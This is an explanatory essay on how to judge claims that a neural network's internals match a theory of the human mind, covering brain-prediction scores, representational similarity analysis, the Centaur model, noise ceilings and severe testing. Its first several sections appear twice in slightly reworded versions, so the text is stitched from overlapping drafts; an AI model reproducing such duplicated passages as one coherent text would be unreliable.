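# Judging claims that a neural network's internals match a theory of the human mind

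## What it means for a network to match a theory of the mind

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It is made of units, each of which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the last layer gives useful answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are neural networks whose basic task is to predict the next piece of a text.

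A neural network learns its weights in training, so nobody knows in advance what its activations will represent. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and many now study brains and networks side by side. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) describes networks as a language in which researchers can write theories of the brain precisely enough to test them. Papers in this field typically report that a network "matches" the brain or fits a theory from psychology. "Matches" can refer to several quite different findings, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as the same.

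### Two tables

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 pictures and records the activations of the 500 units in one layer. The result is a table with 1,000 rows, one per picture, and 500 columns, one per unit.

Brain responses can be put in a table too, though this takes more effort. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Electrodes pick up neurons' electrical signals directly and much faster, but only at the few places where they are placed. With either method, the table's rows are stimuli and its columns are recording sites. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI data from ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second video clips. Each person saw most clips three times and the 102 clips reserved for testing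 ten times. The researchers averaged over the repeats to get one row per clip. They then ran the same clips through 47 networks and averaged each network's activations over the three seconds, which gave tables with matching rows.

Reading data is messier because words arrive faster than scans. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used, among other data, recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. Each word appeared for half a second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, for a total of 1,211 images per reader. Each row is therefore one image, and the network's half of the row has to come from several consecutive words.

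The rows of the two tables line up, but the columns don't. There is no reason for unit 12 to correspond to voxel 12, and there may be ten times as many units as voxels, or the reverse. Researchers can handle this mismatch in several ways, and their choice largely determines what they can justifiably conclude.

### Four claims

The simplest claim is that the network behaves like people, regardless of its internals. A prominent example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants from training, and Centaur predicted those people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all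 but one of the experiments compared.

Another claim is that the network's activity predicts brain activity. To test this, a researcher fits a weighted sum of the network's activations to a voxel's activity, then checks its predictions on data not used to choose the weights. Binz and colleagues did this with scans of 94 people playing a game of repeated choices, and Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than the original Llama's did.

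A claim about geometry concerns the distances between concepts. If people treat "dog" and "wolf" as close and "dog" and "spoon" as far apart, a network that matches them should do the same. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares the arrangement of concepts in many language models with the arrangement in people. Models that scored well on a set of hard reasoning problems mostly had more human-like arrangements, but some high scorers' arrangements were noticeably less human-like than their scores would suggest.

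The most ambitious claim is that the network carries out the process a theory describes. The two-step task, the game used in the Centaur scans, shows how much more this claim requires. A player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own usual planet with probability 0.7 and to the other planet with probability 0.3. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that changes slowly during the game. People choose spaceships through a mix of habit and planning. If a player takes ship 1, lands on its less likely planet and finds treasure, habit would lead the player to take ship 1 again because that choice was followed by treasure, while planning would lead the player to take ship 2 because it is more likely to return to that planet.

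Psychologists have written both strategies down as calculations. The creature of habit nudges its estimate of an option after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

The planner calculates a ship's worth by multiplying the chance of reaching each planet by that planet's value and adding the results. If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the ship that usually reaches the better one is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the other ship is worth 0.38. The claim that a network carries out this process means that something inside it holds the 0.7 and the 0.3, something else holds the planets' values, and a later step combines them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing on its own, produced habitual runs, planned runs and mixtures, as people do. This finding is about behaviour, and they describe turning the model into a theory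 as the next step.

### Why one claim does not deliver the next

Networks that perform equally well on a task can differ considerably in how well they predict brain activity. Merlin and Toneva trained language models to keep predicting words well while removing whatever in their activations helped to predict the reader's brain activity. With one model, BERT, and the *Harry Potter* scans, brain prediction fell significantly relative to a control network for six of the eight readers, while word prediction did not differ detectably. However, word prediction is only a small part of behaviour, and the networks did perform differently on broader tests of language.

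Predicting brain responses well doesn't guarantee a match in geometry either. Höfling and colleagues scored the same networks on the same scans in both ways. On prediction, the best networks equalled or beat the agreement between one person's brain and another's in almost every visual region. The researchers saw no such saturation on geometry. The two scores can differ if, say, only ten of a layer's 1,000 units track what a voxel tracks and the other 990 do something else. A weighted sum can predict the voxel very well by relying on the ten and ignoring the rest. But the distances between rows depend on all 1,000 units, and the 990 will dominate them. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) also cites earlier work in which differently structured networks predicted brain responses about equally well.

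Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of the networks, they pushed the units to specialise, each in its own digit. Both the specialised and the ordinary networks got about 98.5% of digits right. On a standard measure of shared geometry, with a maximum of 1, the specialised networks resembled the ordinary ones (0.961) as closely as the ordinary ones resembled each other (0.958). Yet a measure of how the units divide up the work fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and the specialised networks did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits. This is possible because units can trade or blend their roles without changing the straight-line distance between any two rows. These are toy networks, and a different division of labour is arguably not yet a different algorithm, but the result shows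 that we can't infer that two networks work the same way just because their distances match.

People are also tempted to infer process directly from behaviour, and Centaur has become the test case. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models, given a description of the two-step task and no further training, fit human choices about as well as Centaur. The paper estimated that fit by a different method, so the comparison is rough. The other models are also language models, so they might work the same way inside as Centaur.

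Their other argument is about the process itself. They say that Centaur cannot be making the small adjustments the theory requires after each reward, because its weights stay fixed while it plays, and that it has no explicit store of the 0.7 and the 0.3. I think only part of this holds up. The theory needs *some* quantity to change after each reward, but that quantity could be in the activations, which change as the transcript of the game grows longer. Finding out whether it is would take experiments on Centaur's internals.

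## What it means for a network to match a theory of the mind

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce a number called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the last layer gives useful answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are neural networks whose basic task is to predict the next piece of a text.

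A neural network learns its weights in training, so nobody knows in advance what its activations will represent. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and many now study brains and networks together. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe networks as a language for writing theories of the brain precisely enough to test them. A typical paper in this field reports that a network "matches" the brain or fits a theory from psychology. The word "matches" can refer to several quite different findings, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

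### Two tables

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 pictures and records the activation of each of the 500 units in one layer. The results form a table with one row per picture and one column per unit.

Brain recordings can also be arranged in a table, though this takes more effort, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each recording site. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Electrodes pick up neurons' electrical signals directly and much faster, but only at the few places where they are placed. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second video clips. Each person saw most clips three times and the 102 clips reserved for testing ten times.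 The researchers averaged the repeats to get one row per clip. They then ran the same clips through 47 networks and averaged each network's activations over the three seconds, which gave tables with matching rows.

Reading data are messier because words arrive faster than scans. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) used, among other data, brain recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. Each word stayed on screen for half a second, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, for a total of 1,211 images per reader. Each row here is one image, so the network's half of the row has to come from several consecutive words.

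The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not. Unit 12 need not correspond to voxel 12, and one table may have ten times as many columns as the other. Researchers have several ways to handle this, and the one they choose largely determines which conclusions they can justify.

### Four claims

The simplest claim is that the network behaves like people, regardless of how its internals work. A prominent example is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants from training, and Centaur predicted those people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments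 they compared.

Another claim is that the network's activity predicts brain activity. The researcher looks for a weighted sum of the network's activations that reproduces a voxel's activity, then tests it on data not used to choose the weights. Binz and colleagues did this, region by region, with scans of 94 people playing a game of repeated choices. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than the original Llama's did.

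A claim about geometry concerns the distances between rows. For example, people treat "dog" as close to "wolf" and far from "spoon", and the claim is that the network does too. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares how language models and people arrange concepts. Models that scored well on a set of hard reasoning problems mostly had more human-like arrangements, but some were noticeably less human-like than their scores would suggest.

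The most ambitious claim is that the network carries out the process a theory describes. The two-step task, the game used in the Centaur scans, illustrates how much more this claim requires. In its usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet with probability 0.7 and to the other ship's usual planet with probability 0.3. There the player picks one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure change slowly during the game. Suppose a player takes ship 1, lands on the less likely planet and finds treasure. A player acting from habit would take ship 1 again because it led to treasure, while a player who plans would take ship 2 because it is more likely to return to that planet. People use a mix of these two strategies.

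Psychologists have written both strategies down as calculations. The creature of habit nudges its estimate of an option after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

The planner multiplies the chance of reaching each planet by that planet's value and adds the results. If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the ship that reaches the better one 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the other ship is worth 0.38. A claim that a network carries out this process means that something inside it represents the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, something else represents the planets' values, and a later step combines them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing on its own, produced habitual runs, planned runs and mixtures of the two, as people do. This is a finding about behaviour, and they describe turning the model into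 a theory as work still to be done.

### Why one claim does not deliver the next

Merlin and Toneva separated language models' behaviour from their ability to predict brain activity. They trained the models both to keep predicting words well and to remove from their activations whatever helped to predict the reader's brain activity. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* scans, this worked for six of the eight readers. Brain prediction fell significantly compared with a control network, while word prediction did not differ detectably. However, word prediction is only a small part of behaviour, and the networks did perform differently on broader tests of language.

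Predicting brain responses well doesn't guarantee a match in geometry either. Höfling and colleagues scored the same networks on both, using the same scans. The best networks' predictions equalled or beat the agreement between one person's brain and another's in almost every visual region. The researchers did not find this for geometry. In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 units, ten might track what a voxel tracks while the other 990 do something else. A weighted sum can rely on the ten alone and predict the voxel very well, but the distances between rows depend on all 1,000 units, so the 990 will dominate them. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites earlier work supporting this, in which differently structured networks predicted brain responses about equally well.

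Two networks can have similar geometry but divide the work among their units differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) compares small networks trained normally to recognise handwritten digits with others whose units were also pushed to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. On a standard measure of shared geometry, where 1 is a perfect match, the specialised networks resembled the ordinary ones (0.961) as closely as the ordinary ones resembled each other (0.958). But a measure of how the units divide the work fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and the specialised networks did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits. Units can trade or blend roles without changing the straight-line distance between the network's responses to any two images. These are toy networks, and a different division of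 labour is arguably not yet a different algorithm, but the result shows that matching distances are not enough to infer matching workings.

People are also tempted to infer process directly from behaviour, and Centaur has become the test case. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees it as a move towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's instructions and concluded that it has a fundamental limitation in understanding them. An outside researcher told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that this shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the broader programme, since Liu and Ding tried only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its context intact.

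Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the two-step task, without further training, and got a fit to human choices comparable to Centaur's. They estimated that fit by a different method, so the comparison is rough. These models might also work the same way internally as Centaur, since they are language models too. The researchers also argue that because Centaur's weights stay fixed while it plays, it lacks the small adjustments after each reward that the theory requires, and that it has no explicit store of the 0.7 and the 0.3. This argument only partly holds up, because the theory requires only that some quantity change after each reward, and that quantity could be in the activations, which change as the transcript of the game grows. Finding out whether it is there would take a severe test, one that the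 claim would probably fail if it were false.

### What counts as a representation

Much of this debate depends on what "representation" means. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes four criteria neuroscientists use to judge whether a neural response represents something, such as the ripeness of an apple. The response should be sensitive to ripeness, so that someone who knew the response could tell whether the apple was ripe. It should be specific, changing mostly when ripeness changes. It should be invariant to other features, such as colour. A researcher who tests only apples that redden as they ripen may have found a response to red, and would need to test ripe green apples to find out. Finally, the response should be functional, meaning that the brain uses it, for instance to decide whether to eat the apple.

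Two of these, sensitivity and specificity, can be written as ratios. Let H be uncertainty in bits, and let I be the amount by which knowing either the feature or the response reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is I divided by the H of the feature, and specificity is I divided by the H of the response. Suppose half the apples are ripe, so ripeness has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that the response takes four equally common values, two that occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. The response fully determines ripeness, so sensitivity is 1. But the response has two bits of uncertainty, so specificity is 0.5, meaning that half of the response's variation is unrelated to ripeness.

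A working definition of a representation is a pattern of activity inside a network or brain that carries information about something and is used by later processing. Researchers may not apply anything so definite. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They described experiments in which, for example, a brain area responds to faces, and asked how far participants agreed with various descriptions. The psychologists and neuroscientists were willing to say that the area "responds to" or "processes" faces. On whether it "represents" them, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree".

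The survey answers clustered around the middle, which suggests that researchers share an uncertainty about what a representation requires rather than splitting into camps. Adding that the brain area feeds a wider network for recognising faces made no detectable difference to the answers, although Pohl and colleagues list use by the rest of the brain among the things neuroscientists try to establish. Favela and Machery raise the possibility of reforming the concept of representation or dropping it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, thinks that conclusion is premature and blames an assumption about the role concepts play in science. When a paper says that a network "represents" something, readers can check whether anyone has shown that later layers use it.

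### Chance and noise

Apophenia is seeing a meaningful pattern in data that do not contain one, as when people see faces in clouds. People comparing networks with brains are prone to it because they nearly always find some resemblance. Doerig and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights explain some of the variation in brain recordings. This happens because a random network still passes on differences in its input. A bright picture and a dark one produce different activations in the network, and they also produce different activity in the brain's visual areas.

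A null model helps show whether a network's score is evidence for the claimed match. It lacks the claimed property but shares everything else that could produce the score. Binz and colleagues used a network with the same architecture as their model but random weights. Merlin and Toneva trained their control network like the others but shuffled the order of the brain scans, which broke the link between words and brain responses. A correlation of 0.3 with brain activity is stronger evidence for the claimed property if the null model gets 0.05 than if it gets 0.28.

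Brain recordings contain noise that no model can predict, so scores also need to be compared with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that noise. Suppose a voxel's responses have a reliability of 0.64, meaning that if the same person sees the same pictures again, the two sets of responses correlate at 0.64. Then 64% of the variation is signal and 36% is noise. A model that predicted the signal perfectly would correlate with the recording at the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. A raw correlation of 0.4 is therefore half of the ceiling. In terms of variance explained, it is only a quarter of the ceiling (0.16 out of 0.64), so it matters which measure a paper reports. Averaging repeated viewings raises the ceiling. With ten viewings of each picture, the reliability in this example would rise to about 0.95 and the highest possible correlation to about 0.97.

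Some researchers measure the top of the scale differently, by testing how well one brain predicts another. Höfling and colleagues predicted each person's brain responses both from another individual's and from the average of everyone else's, and the average gave a substantially higher benchmark. A network reported to beat "brain-to-brain agreement" may therefore have beaten only the benchmark based on pairs of people.

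### Errors in both directions

A false match harms psychology because researchers may base theories of human thought on a system that works in some other way. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, which is reasonable as long as its predictions hold, but risky if anyone takes the predictions as evidence of a shared process. False matches also matter for AI safety. Merlin and Toneva note that some researchers expect brain-aligned models to be safer and more trustworthy, but that expectation is unfounded if the alignment is an artefact. A false match is even more serious when the claim is that a language model contains a global workspace, a structure that one theory ties to consciousness.

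Too much suspicion also leads to mistakes. Someone who ignored the noise ceiling would dismiss the correlation of 0.4 above, though it captures a fair part of what could be predicted. Merlin and Toneva tested their networks on more than 200 language datasets. The networks that had lost their brain-predicting information did worse overall than the shuffled controls, with the largest losses in syntax and meaning. The effect was weaker in GPT-2, one of the three model families. Anyone who had already dismissed brain prediction as a statistical curiosity would have had no reason to look for this effect.

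## Turning a theory into a claim that could fail

Most theories of the mind are about people and don't specify what anyone should find inside a network. Researchers have to work that out themselves, preferably before they see any results. They need to list what the theory requires, mark which requirements rival theories share, decide what each requirement would look like in a network, and name a result that would count against the claim that the network matches the theory.

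### Listing what the theory requires

The two-step task is a convenient example because it has two clear rival theories, planning and habit. Both require a player to estimate the value of each option, update the estimate after a reward and favour the option with the higher estimate, so finding these features in a network would not show whether it plans. Planning also uses each ship's chances of reaching each planet, while habit ignores them.

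| Requirement | Does habit share it? | What it would look like in a network | Result against a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards change an estimate of value | Yes | Some activity rises after treasure and falls after none | No activity tracks recent rewards |
| The player favours the higher estimate | Yes | Later layers use that activity to choose | Changing the activity has no effect on choices |
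| The player knows where the ships tend to go | No | Some activity represents the 0.7 and the 0.3 | Activity tracks only which ship last led to treasure |
| The player combines those chances with the planets' values | No | A later step weights each planet's value by the chance of reaching it | Swapping the chances has no effect on the choice of ship |

The last row gives the sharpest test. In the earlier example, a planner values the ships at 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose a researcher finds the activity that represents the chances and swaps the 0.7 and the 0.3. A network that plans should then value the ships at 0.38 and 0.62 and change its preference, while a network that acts from habit should behave as before. If the network does behave as before, the researcher has to give up the claim that it plans or show that the swap missed the right activity.

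Overall agreement with human choices is a much weaker test. If we consider only the last flight, habit and planning favour the same ship whenever that flight reached the ship's usual planet, which happens 70% of the time. A network that cannot plan could therefore make most of the same choices as a planner. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can fit a whole dataset well and still fail on the few conditions that experimenters designed to separate the theories.

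A claim is easier to test if researchers state their linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects something measurable in the network with something measurable in people. A common one is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a network gives to a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, so it should take longer to read than a word with a probability of 1/2, which has a surprisal of 1 bit. But different networks give quite different surprisals for the same text, and larger networks don't necessarily predict reading times better. A network may also fit human data well under one linking hypothesis and badly under another, so a claim that doesn't specify the link is hard to refute.

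Some theories share so many predictions that researchers take decades to separate them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives the example of learned helplessness. After dogs received shocks they couldn't control, they failed to escape later shocks they could have ended. Psychologists long thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Passivity might instead be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, which it learns to suppress when it has control. Both theories predict the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

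The two theories of helplessness predict different outcomes for a rat that can end its shocks while an experimenter silences part of its prefrontal cortex. If helplessness is learned, this rat has not learned it and should cope normally later. If passivity is the default and that brain region suppresses it, the rat should become passive. When Amat and colleagues ran the experiment, the rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control over the shocks.

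Comparable experiments on machines are rare. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none did so conclusively.

### From a good score to a match

Researchers often infer a match from a good score by arguing that a brain-like model would predict brain data, that this model does, and that it is therefore brain-like. Guest and Martin (2023) used formal logic to examine such arguments in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. This argument is deductively invalid because models that aren't brain-like might predict brain data too, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

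The argument would be valid if its first premise were reversed to "if a model predicts brain data, it is brain-like." Guest and Martin think much of the literature reads as if researchers accepted this reversed premise, but they doubt that anyone explicitly believes it. All sorts of things correlate with brain data. In a cautionary example they cite, neural activity in a mouse's brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

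They also point to how researchers react to failures. An image-recognition network may label a panda a gibbon after someone alters the pixels in a way people can't see. If predicting human data guaranteed that a network worked like a human, this failure would mean that the network had never really predicted human data. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism.

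If we assume that a brain-like model would predict brain data, then a model that fails to predict it isn't brain-like. But a low score needs careful interpretation, because noisy recordings or a poor linking hypothesis can also produce one.

Scientists rarely rely on deduction alone, and often use inference to the best explanation, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Guest and Martin note that this has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. They suspect the field may not have any yet. That seems too pessimistic for modest claims. If a trained network predicts brain data much better than the same network with random weights, the best explanation is probably that training gave it something useful for predicting the brain. The result is much weaker evidence that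 the network and the brain share a process, because a network that worked differently might have scored just as well.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo built an account of evidence around this problem, developing an idea of Karl Popper's. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and probably would not have agreed so well if it were false. Her weaker, minimal requirement is that a method's failure to find flaws in a claim is poor evidence for the claim if the method had practically no chance of finding any.

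In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers who compare networks with people often make strong claims without severe tests, and they partly blame peer review. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates the problem. People and networks learn from labelled examples to sort objects into categories. The categories depend on how an object's parts are arranged, such as which part is on top, but the learners aren't told this. Both do well on new objects that keep the arrangement. When the experimenters keep the parts but swap their positions, people change their answers and the networks do not. Testing the networks on thousands more objects with the original arrangement would not have revealed this difference.

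Language models raise a further difficulty, because their training text may already describe the result. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, high after a story about a traumatic event, and in between after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three language models from other developers to predict how a person who had read the same texts would score. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment would therefore probably have come out the same way whether GPT-4 had something like anxiety or was just continuing the text plausibly.

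This doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked such a state, since a model that had one would give the same answers. In new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast predicted. Schulz and Scheuber regard that as a reason to look inside the model, not as evidence of such a state.

The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, discuss Mayo's example of water leaking from a plant's cooling system. The water should be around 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152, and such averages have a standard deviation of 1. If the true temperature were 150, the average would have come out below 152 about 98% of the time, so the claim that the water is hotter than 150 has passed a severe test. But if the true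 temperature were 153, the average would have come out below 152 only about 16% of the time, so the claim that the water is hotter than 153 has a severity of only 0.16.

Strict tests can also reject claims that have some support. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reports that strict controls could account for the apparent match between language models and brain recordings. Regularities in natural text, such as the resemblance between neighbouring moments, can help a flexible method predict recordings even if the language model contributes nothing special. But as the paper notes, such controls can also absorb some genuine language-related structure, and requiring a model to pass every check can turn partial evidence into a negative verdict. Failing such a test counts against a strong claim of shared structure, but it doesn't show that language models and brains are unrelated.

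### Useful models that are wrong

Some modellers think critics like Bowers ask too much. Love and Mok (2023), responding to an earlier critique of vision models by Bowers and colleagues, argue that an incomplete science will inevitably have imperfect models. They think the most basic test is whether a model can perform its intended task. Wichmann et al. (2023) add that a model's failures may be temporary. In little more than a decade, some image-recognition networks came to match or outperform people on many kinds of distorted image. Earlier networks relied too much on texture, but some newer ones rely on shape, as people do.

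These are good reasons to keep building networks, but showing that a network is useful takes different evidence from showing that it shares a process with the human mind. A network that predicts how people will respond to an evacuation order could save lives even if it works nothing like a person, as long as its predictions hold up in real emergencies. Pirolli recommends this approach for Centaur, which could be useful in disaster response and medicine without any claims about cognition.

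The possibility of a better model doesn't support a claim about an existing one either. In a comment on Mayo's blog post, Bowers accepts that another model might succeed where Centaur fails, but points out that Centaur still fails. Researchers cause confusion when they claim in a paper's title that a model and the human mind share a process, but defend only the model's usefulness when challenged.

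### How much a finding should count

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why one risky prediction can be worth more than several safe ones. Suppose we initially put the odds that a network fits a theory at 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Each finding changes the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if the theory fits ÷ probability of the finding in any trained network)

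One team reports five independent findings. Each has a probability of 0.9 if the theory fits and 0.7 in any trained network, so each multiplies the odds that the theory fits by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Together they multiply the odds by about 3.5, which raises the probability that the theory fits from 20% to 47%. Another team reports a single finding, with a probability of 0.6 if the theory fits and 0.05 in any trained network. This finding multiplies the odds by 12, which raises the probability from 20% to 75%. The first team would need about ten of its findings to raise the probability that much.

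The five findings also have to be independent. If they all arise because the network tracks word length, they count as one finding and multiply the odds by only 1.29. Failures have to be counted too, because a safe prediction that fails multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or a third. Four successes and one failure would therefore leave the theory slightly less likely than before, but a paper that reported only the successes would make it look more likely.

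van Dongen and colleagues think specific predictions are what make a test severe. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts three days of rain in Turin next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days have exactly three wet ones, but only one pattern has rain on exactly those dates. Naming the dates is much riskier, so getting them right is much more impressive.

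Mayo objects that such ratios compare a theory only with the rivals someone thought to include. Seeing a white swan is infinitely more probable if 90% of swans are white than if all are black, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90%, since it could easily be 30%. The factor of 12 has the same weakness. If a network that had merely been trained on text about the theory would also produce the finding with probability 0.6, the finding can't distinguish that network from one that fits the theory.

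Mayo also objects that the ratio ignores how researchers arrived at their hypothesis. Suppose the second team searched 20 layers and reported the one where the finding appeared. If the layers were independent, the finding would have a 64% chance of appearing in at least one layer of any trained network (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5% in a layer chosen in advance. The ratio could then be at most about 1.6. Calculating the probabilities for the whole search would solve this problem, but readers can only do that if they know about the search.

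### How much detail a match needs

Two systems can match in function, algorithm or mechanism. They match in function if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, as a child and a calculator do when both add 27 and 15. They match in algorithm if they also use the same kinds of representation and the same steps. The child and the calculator probably don't match in this way, since the child may carry a ten while the calculator works in binary. A match in mechanism requires similar physical parts that affect one another in similar ways. Shah and colleagues use a related distinction from the vision scientist David Marr to warn that a model can solve the same task as people but use different representations or search strategies.

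Functionalists argue that a memory or an expectation is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to, and that the physical details don't matter. Neurons can fill that role, but so could something else, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. This view makes it easier for psychology to apply the same theory to different species, and it makes comparisons with machines possible. Schulz and Scheuber compare machines and people at the level of computation, because a machine has no serotonin, genes or childhood. An uncontrollable shock to a rat and an uncontrollable failure for a software agent can both carry the information that actions make no difference. Schulz and Scheuber say a match would show only that the theory's computation is enough to produce the human finding in that machine. Showing that people work the same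 way would still require evidence from people.

Multiple realizability is also the main argument against ignoring implementation. Guest and Martin imagine two clocks that look identical and keep the same time, one with gears and the other with a microchip. Nobody could learn how the gears work by studying the chip. Similarly, neuroscientists can't learn how the brain does something from a model that only matches its function. Implementation can also affect behaviour under unusual conditions. The clock with gears stops if nobody winds it, and the other stops when its battery runs out. A theory about fatigue, drugs or brain damage may therefore need physical details that a theory about choosing spaceships can ignore.

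A very abstract match can be trivial, too. Guest and Martin point out that networks and brains both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but this is true of everything the brain does and doesn't explain any of it. At the most detailed level, no program on a silicon chip will match a neuron's chemistry.

The functionalist argument shows that a network could share a process with people, but not that matching outputs are enough. Most functionalists care about the roles of internal states, which behaviour alone may not reveal. The right level of detail depends on the theory. The claim that a system plans in the two-step task is about its algorithm, so the steps matter, whether neurons or silicon carry them out.

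Even a claim about "the same steps" needs to define what counts as the same. Guest and Martin note that modern processors predict which instructions are coming and run them early, so the steps on the chip can differ from those in the program. For the two-step task, a reasonable standard is that the network combines the chances with the values before it chooses a ship. The network could spread the multiplication over several layers and still meet that standard.

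## Comparing patterns of similarity

Claims about geometry are easier to test than claims about process. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, introduced the usual method, RSA. A researcher calculates how much each system's responses differ for every pair of stimuli, then checks whether the pairs that differ most in one system also differ most in the other.

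### From responses to a score

After choosing the stimuli and recording both systems' responses to them, the researcher needs a measure of distance. A common choice is one minus the correlation between two response patterns:

d(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j)

r(i, j) = Σ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ) ÷ √[Σ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)² × Σ (xⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ)²]

Here xᵢₖ is the response of voxel (or unit) k to stimulus i, x̄ᵢ is the average response to stimulus i, and the sums run over all voxels. Suppose three voxels respond to a dog with 1, 2 and 3, to a wolf with 2, 4 and 6, and to a spoon with 3, 2 and 1. The dog and wolf patterns correlate perfectly, so their distance is 0, although the wolf produced twice as much activity. The dog and spoon patterns have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 2, the largest possible. Straight-line distance would separate the dog from the wolf, so the choice of measure depends on whether the strength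 of a response matters to the claim.

The distances go into a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. A brain region with 5,000 voxels and a layer with 500 units give matrices of the same size if the stimuli are the same, so RSA can compare them without matching voxels to units. Each distance appears twice, once above the diagonal and once below, so researchers use only the upper triangle. They also leave out the diagonal, because a stimulus is at zero distance from itself in any system and counting those guaranteed agreements would inflate the score. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) is about errors of this kind.

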